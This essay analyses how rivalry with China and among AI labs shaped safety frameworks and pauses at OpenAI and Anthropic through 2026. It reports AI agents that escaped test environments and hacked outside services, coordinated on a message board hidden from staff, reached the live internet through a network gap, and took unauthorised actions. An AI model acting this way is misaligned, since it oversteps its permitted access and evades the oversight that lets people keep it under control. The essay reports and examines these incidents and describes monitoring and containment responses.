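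Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, comes closer to openly accepting the risk. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes him saying that the country must be as careful "as humanly possible, but we cannot slow down". His reason is that self-improving AI could make a lead permanent. In the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could build more. If a country that falls behind in AI can never catch up, even a short delay now might decide the contest, and *d* is large.

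In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). Taken literally, this makes *L* so large that almost any accident would be worth risking, but he probably did not mean it literally. The administration had chosen him to lead that month's talks with China on AI, and the Center for American Progress urged both sides to use them to discuss losing control of AI models.

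### Statements from Beijing and the hotline

Chinese officials usually present speed and safety as compatible. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos forum that drivers cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless their brakes work. Neither statement includes a claim that beating the United States is worth an accident, but both are weak evidence of caution. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who praises it may be thinking of political control as much as accidents, since the 2023 rules also require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

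The Chinese press treated Amodei's essay as an attack. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang calling his claims "hostile" and "groundless". Xiang also said Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation on pacing while trying to hold back its AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese models. China Daily likewise saw the essay as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Morales, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce had dismissed the American accusations about distillation a few days earlier.

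Chinese commentators have an interest in discrediting export controls, but Xiang's objection still holds. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to a pace that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries with the laggard, which would offer China a benefit instead of a threat.

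On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and further talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. The American statement uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

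The channel somewhat supports the view that dangerous rivals have reason to be careful, because each could mistake the other's accident for an attack. It is much weaker than the 1971 nuclear agreement, which required each side to report certain incidents immediately. In the sentences announcing the AI channel, neither government defines an incident or promises to report one. Bessent had said less than three weeks earlier that nothing else would matter, so harsh talk about a rival did not prevent a modest agreement with it.

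### Does safety lose the race?

Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sets aside whether "race" is the right word and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win one. He identifies three assumptions behind the idea:

- a burst of speed creates a lasting lead;
- safety rules slow innovation substantially;
- racing without safeguards makes a country more secure.

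Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which counts against the first argument. If leads disappear that quickly, skipping precautions to gain a few months brings little benefit, and Brose's claim about permanent leads is wrong, at least so far. But people who favour speed can cite the same figures, since a country with a lead of only a few months could lose it by pausing.

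Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes largely from environmental rules, which researchers have found to have small effects on competitiveness. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that the effect of AI safety is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, abandoning safety rules barely changes *d* and justifies almost no extra accident risk. This argument works well for rules about testing and disclosure, but it does not cover Amodei's proposal to slow all frontier AI development by months or years.

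On the third assumption, Abiri argues that weaker rules would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, put biological weapons within reach of more people later, and eventually leave countries with systems they cannot control. The first two dangers come mostly from hostile people. Only loss of control is clearly an accident, and on that danger his argument matches the race models, in which each side's haste endangers both.

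### What the public prefers

Trump and Hegseth put speed first, but most people seem to want the opposite. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal was randomly assigned to aim at safety or innovation, rely on government or companies, and apply nationally or internationally.

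People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56% of the time and other proposals about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. That was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces and policing, and Americans were among those who held it most strongly. In China the result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072).

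The survey cannot show how fear of a rival affects these preferences, because none of the proposals mentioned a rival. A survey could test this by telling a random half of respondents that another country was about to take the lead. The closest evidence is that respondents in China preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favoured international cooperation.

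Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. The first group also preferred safety, but less strongly. Most ministers and chief executives come from that group, so the people who decide how much AI risk to accept may accept more of it than the public would.

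## Have AI safety commitments weakened because of rivals?

Since 2023, several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are rules for how their leaders decide how much AI risk to accept. In these frameworks, a company describes dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add before it trains or releases such a model. Because anyone can compare successive versions, the frameworks are better evidence than speeches of how much risk companies accept.

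In 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety commitments, partly because of what other developers might do. From July 2026 both became more cautious, although they kept competing.

| Date | Change | Direction | Rival named | Reason given | Incident just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system | Looser | "Another frontier AI developer" | A competitor could change the level of danger | None cited |
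| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to hold back unsafe models whatever others do | Looser | Other AI developers | Others might not stop; unclear thresholds; political climate | None cited |
| July 2026 | Staff at four companies ask for a way to slow AI | Tighter, if governments act | Other countries, as partners | AI may need slowing | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face |
| July–August 2026 | Anthropic pauses some training and testing | Tighter | None | Time to improve monitoring and containment | Its models act without permission in security tests |
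| August 2026 | OpenAI discloses its first pause | Tighter | None | Safeguards must stay ahead of abilities | Hugging Face; signs that a new model is a "Critical" hacking risk |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again | Tighter | None | A gap in its network controls | A model in training reaches the internet |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI proposes shared limits on AI's abilities | Tighter, if labs agree | Other labs, as partners | Keeping people in control | None cited |
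| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model and pauses general releases | Tighter | Authoritarian states, as a reason not to stop altogether | Security and alignment | None, according to Anthropic |

### OpenAI's clause for careless competitors

The April 2025 clause appears in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on four conditions:

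- It rigorously confirms that the danger in the world has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

A company can easily be more protective than a careless competitor, so a lot depends on the judgement about overall risk. That judgement should differ for misuse and accidents. If a competitor has already released a model that will help anyone design a dangerous virus, a second model with the same fault adds little danger, because terrorists can already use the first. But if the competitor's system has a 10% chance of escaping human control, and OpenAI runs another with an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, so the second system adds almost as much danger as the first.

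A competitor's carelessness is therefore a fairly good reason to relax protections against misuse but a poor one to relax protections against accidents. OpenAI did not draw this distinction when it announced the clause, although its framework covers both biological weapons and AI systems that improve themselves.

Other companies had already made their promises depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The same month, Meta published a framework with thresholds based on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Under that rule, Meta has fewer obligations once its competitors have released an equally dangerous model.

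### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant a delay. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement had little to do with a foreign enemy. The company had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but tests often left this unclear. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show whether they were safe or dangerous. Without clear evidence, Anthropic struggled to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also described an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments were prioritizing competitiveness and growth.

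Anthropic's remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

That is a good reason not to promise the safeguards, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to wait. If nobody can yet make a model secure, a company that has promised not to build it without security can keep its promise by not building it. To justify dropping the promise, Anthropic also needed to argue that waiting while its rivals went ahead would do harm.

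It makes that argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.
3. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry.
4. The world could therefore end up less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

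Gan's model of a three-way race gives some reason to doubt this conclusion, because a lab that slowed down alone still reduced the chance of catastrophe. But the model leaves out safety research, and losing a careful lab's research could outweigh the benefit of its slowdown. Anthropic has to show that its work at the frontier reduces the risk by more than its presence in the race increases it.

Anthropic fears a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but it changed the policy in advance because it thought the situation was likely.

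The old promise was also less absolute than Anthropic now suggests. The first version, from September 2023, allowed for loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. The exception therefore covered any careless competitor, not just a hostile state, well over a year before the 2026 rewrite.

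### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic did not make all its promises depend on competitors. It still plans certain safeguards whatever others do, including protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But its promises to delay now appear mainly in Appendix A, under scenarios that depend on what competitors are doing:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
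- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their protections.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

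"Highly capable" means, roughly, that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that Anthropic sees automated AI research doubling the rate of progress, or expects it to.

The first commitment resembles the *D*/*e* rule in Armstrong and his colleagues' model, where a leader uses its lead to be safer. But neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, the situation in which race models predict the most danger. Suppose four companies have highly capable models and three can show that theirs are safe. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and not every competitor is careful, so Appendix A requires no delay.

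Anthropic answers that it might still pause. In April 2026 it added that Appendix A does not rule out pausing in other circumstances, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This statement of intent is much harder for outsiders to enforce than a rule.

The new policy also makes accepted risk easier to see, and in at least this respect Anthropic has to be more candid than NASA was about Apollo. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If that comparison is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

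The Next Web lists the February change among a series of reversals, in which Anthropic warned of a threat to civilisation, weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model and later released it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

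### Loosening that had nothing to do with rivals

Anthropic also loosened its rules several times without mentioning competitors. According to the change log in Anthropic's policy, it raised the longest interval between full tests from three months to six in October 2024, because frequent testing left teams too little time to test thoroughly. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard to a model, it stopped requiring the standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model. It argued that stolen models were not the main danger at that level of model ability.

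In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. A model would not count if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had been hard to define.

These reasons may all be sincere, but NASA also had sincere reasons each time it tolerated a little more damage to the Space Shuttle's O-rings. Competition may still have contributed, because frequent tests are more burdensome for a company that releases models quickly. But Anthropic would probably have revised some of these rules even without a rival, because it wrote the first version in 2023, when its models could do little more than chat.

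### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Amodei later cited this incident when he called for a slowdown. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

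More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary, but the letter did not itself halt any work. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours. The mechanism was meant to let companies and countries slow down together, which would remove the main reason Anthropic had given for not promising to stop alone.

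OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for such a mechanism. It described what it had stopped in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August:

- Immediately after the hack, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let individual projects resume as they met new controls.
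- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI also required automated monitoring of much more of its training and testing. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

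Anthropic had slowed some of its work too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped training those models in the riskier environments. It had resumed most of this work by the start of September. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

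OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August without waiting for Anthropic to do the same. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI could not have been copying Anthropic's partial pause, because Anthropic did not disclose it until about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. However, a two-week pause in part of the work is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended stop in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so OpenAI's decision shows only that companies will accept small delays without waiting for rivals.

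### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that translates web addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报.

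OpenAI stopped that training run permanently. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The pause covered only internal work, so customers could still use ChatGPT and build products on OpenAI's models.

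OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). OpenAI had announced the wider halt on 25 September, so the wider halt may have lasted less than 11 days.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. President Trump said around the same time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He told reporters that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". OpenAI slowed down after the accident even though the president was using China to argue against slowing down.

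The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed four days later. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access. Evaluators can find and report a danger, but giving them access does not pause training or limit risk. The accord was therefore compatible with Trump's refusal to slow down.

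OpenAI made some of its changes permanent. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from training to release. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. These changes matter more than the 11 days because they also reduce the risk from later models.

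### Did the incidents cause the pauses?

In an August announcement, OpenAI said its work on new safeguards had become more urgent because of the Hugging Face hack and evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. But it told reporters the same day that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The April 2025 framework that contains the clause about careless competitors also sets the Critical threshold. It requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model, not just before releasing it. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might meet the threshold, so part of the slowdown that month came from a written commitment that did not depend on competitors.

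The hack still explains much of OpenAI's response. OpenAI stopped tool use in its research systems immediately afterwards, before it decided about Astra. The September pause was tied even more closely to what had gone wrong, because it was to last until staff had fixed the gap and retested the system. Anthropic likewise paused the kinds of training and testing involved in its own incidents. In each case, the company mainly stopped the activity that had gone wrong, which would be a strange choice if it had only wanted to impress the public.

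Some people credited the staff letter with the pauses. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called them a possible "success story" for the letter. The letter may have made slowing down more respectable, but the incidents had also prompted the letter.

A deliberate trade-off between accident risk and falling behind can explain this tightening, even if the companies' view of their rivals did not change. Suppose a company would accept up to a 20% chance of a serious accident to keep its place in the race, and thinks the chance is 10%. If it concludes after an escape that the chance is 25%, it should stop, even though its rivals are as close as ever. It can resume once added safeguards bring the chance back to 20% or less. The pauses followed this pattern, although neither company has published such a threshold.

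The incidents also revealed a risk that OpenAI had not fully measured. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every use of tools. This fits the view that people under threat look less hard for danger, but a simpler explanation is that monitoring takes time and money. A company competing on speed and price has a reason to save both, even if it feels no fear.

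### What stopped on 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced plans for greater caution on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's plan does not yet stop any AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but also say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that labs would have to agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

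Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy the model. Separately, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

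It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable. None of these measures removes customers' access to existing models, and a pause in general release still allows use inside the company or by selected partners.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. If so, incidents do not explain all the tightening. Anthropic was under other pressures. Safety researchers had left the company, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and lawmakers were calling for new restrictions. The earlier incidents had changed what people thought AI agents might do, so their influence probably lasted into November.

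Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always favours speed, but it covers only one morning's trading. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread that weekend, which could also have attracted buyers.

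### American competitors or China?

The companies' documents suggest that commercial competition explains the loosening better than fear of China does. OpenAI wrote its competitor clause a month after warning the White House about China, but the clause covers any frontier developer, including American ones. Anthropic's policy refers to competitors and other developers but never to China. Anthropic added its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, three months before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors with a cheap and capable model.

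This is not conclusive, because "another frontier developer" could be DeepSeek. A careless Chinese lab could also keep Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors from taking effect. Anthropic found that few leading Chinese labs had published safety results, so this could easily happen if one of the rest caught up.

Anthropic's waiting period is more revealing. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that American law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic committed to only 14 days by itself. A law of this kind would bind Anthropic's American competitors but not Chinese labs, so the Chinese threat would be much the same under either wait. Competition with other American companies is therefore the more likely reason for the difference. (The comparison is rough, because the 14-day wait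 is a trial and may apply to smaller advances than the proposed law would.)

Amodei describes the race in similar terms. He called a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the gap is three months, a company that delays by six weeks loses nearly half of its lead. American competitors therefore seem to affect how long Anthropic will wait. Amodei cites China as a reason not to stop altogether, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

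Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he accepts in principle that an accident could be worse than losing to China. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises Anthropic, thinks the company underestimates the danger of an accident. But he agrees with Amodei about China, and writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

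Fear of China may also have weakened the promises indirectly. If that fear makes the US government reluctant to regulate, a careful company has no assurance that its American competitors will slow down too. It may loosen its own rules because of those competitors, without ever mentioning China. Anthropic gave the political climate as one reason for its February rewrite, and the same climate had produced the Pentagon's strategy in January.

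### When rivalry makes companies more careful

Rivalry also strengthened some safeguards. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to make it harder to steal, and the potential thieves include foreign governments, so a dangerous rival gave it a reason to slow down. This only weakly supports the view that rivals make people more careful, because theft is not an accident, although thieves could cause one by running a stolen model without its safeguards.

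Competition for employees can have a similar effect. Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies whose offers they had declined which responsible practices had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies then became much more interested in the practices, he says. This is part of what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic's announcement in February gives the idea some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

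But a company can lead this race while also speeding up the race to build more capable AI. Amodei acknowledges the tension, because he thinks being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. He adds that a company can still have some influence without being in front. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place, especially since he considers even the best current safety practices inadequate.

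### Promises and conduct

Promises and conduct moved in opposite directions in 2026. In February, Anthropic gave up a broad commitment to wait, but later in the year it delayed training and releases even though no rule in Appendix A clearly required it to. OpenAI kept its clause about careless competitors but became stricter in practice. A researcher who read only the frameworks would have concluded that both companies were accepting more accident risk, but their pauses suggested they were accepting less.

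The pauses are better evidence of what the companies will do when an accident has just frightened them, because the companies gave up time and money to pause. But the pauses were short and partial, and the companies decided when to end them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not case-by-case decisions. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such accidents.

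A promise matters most when it is hard to keep, for instance when a competitor is about to overtake a company that has not had a recent accident. None of the pauses tested whether a company would keep its promise in that situation. Anthropic's current delay might, because the company has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January 2027. Its competitors may have released stronger models by then, and Anthropic will judge whether its own progress is good enough.
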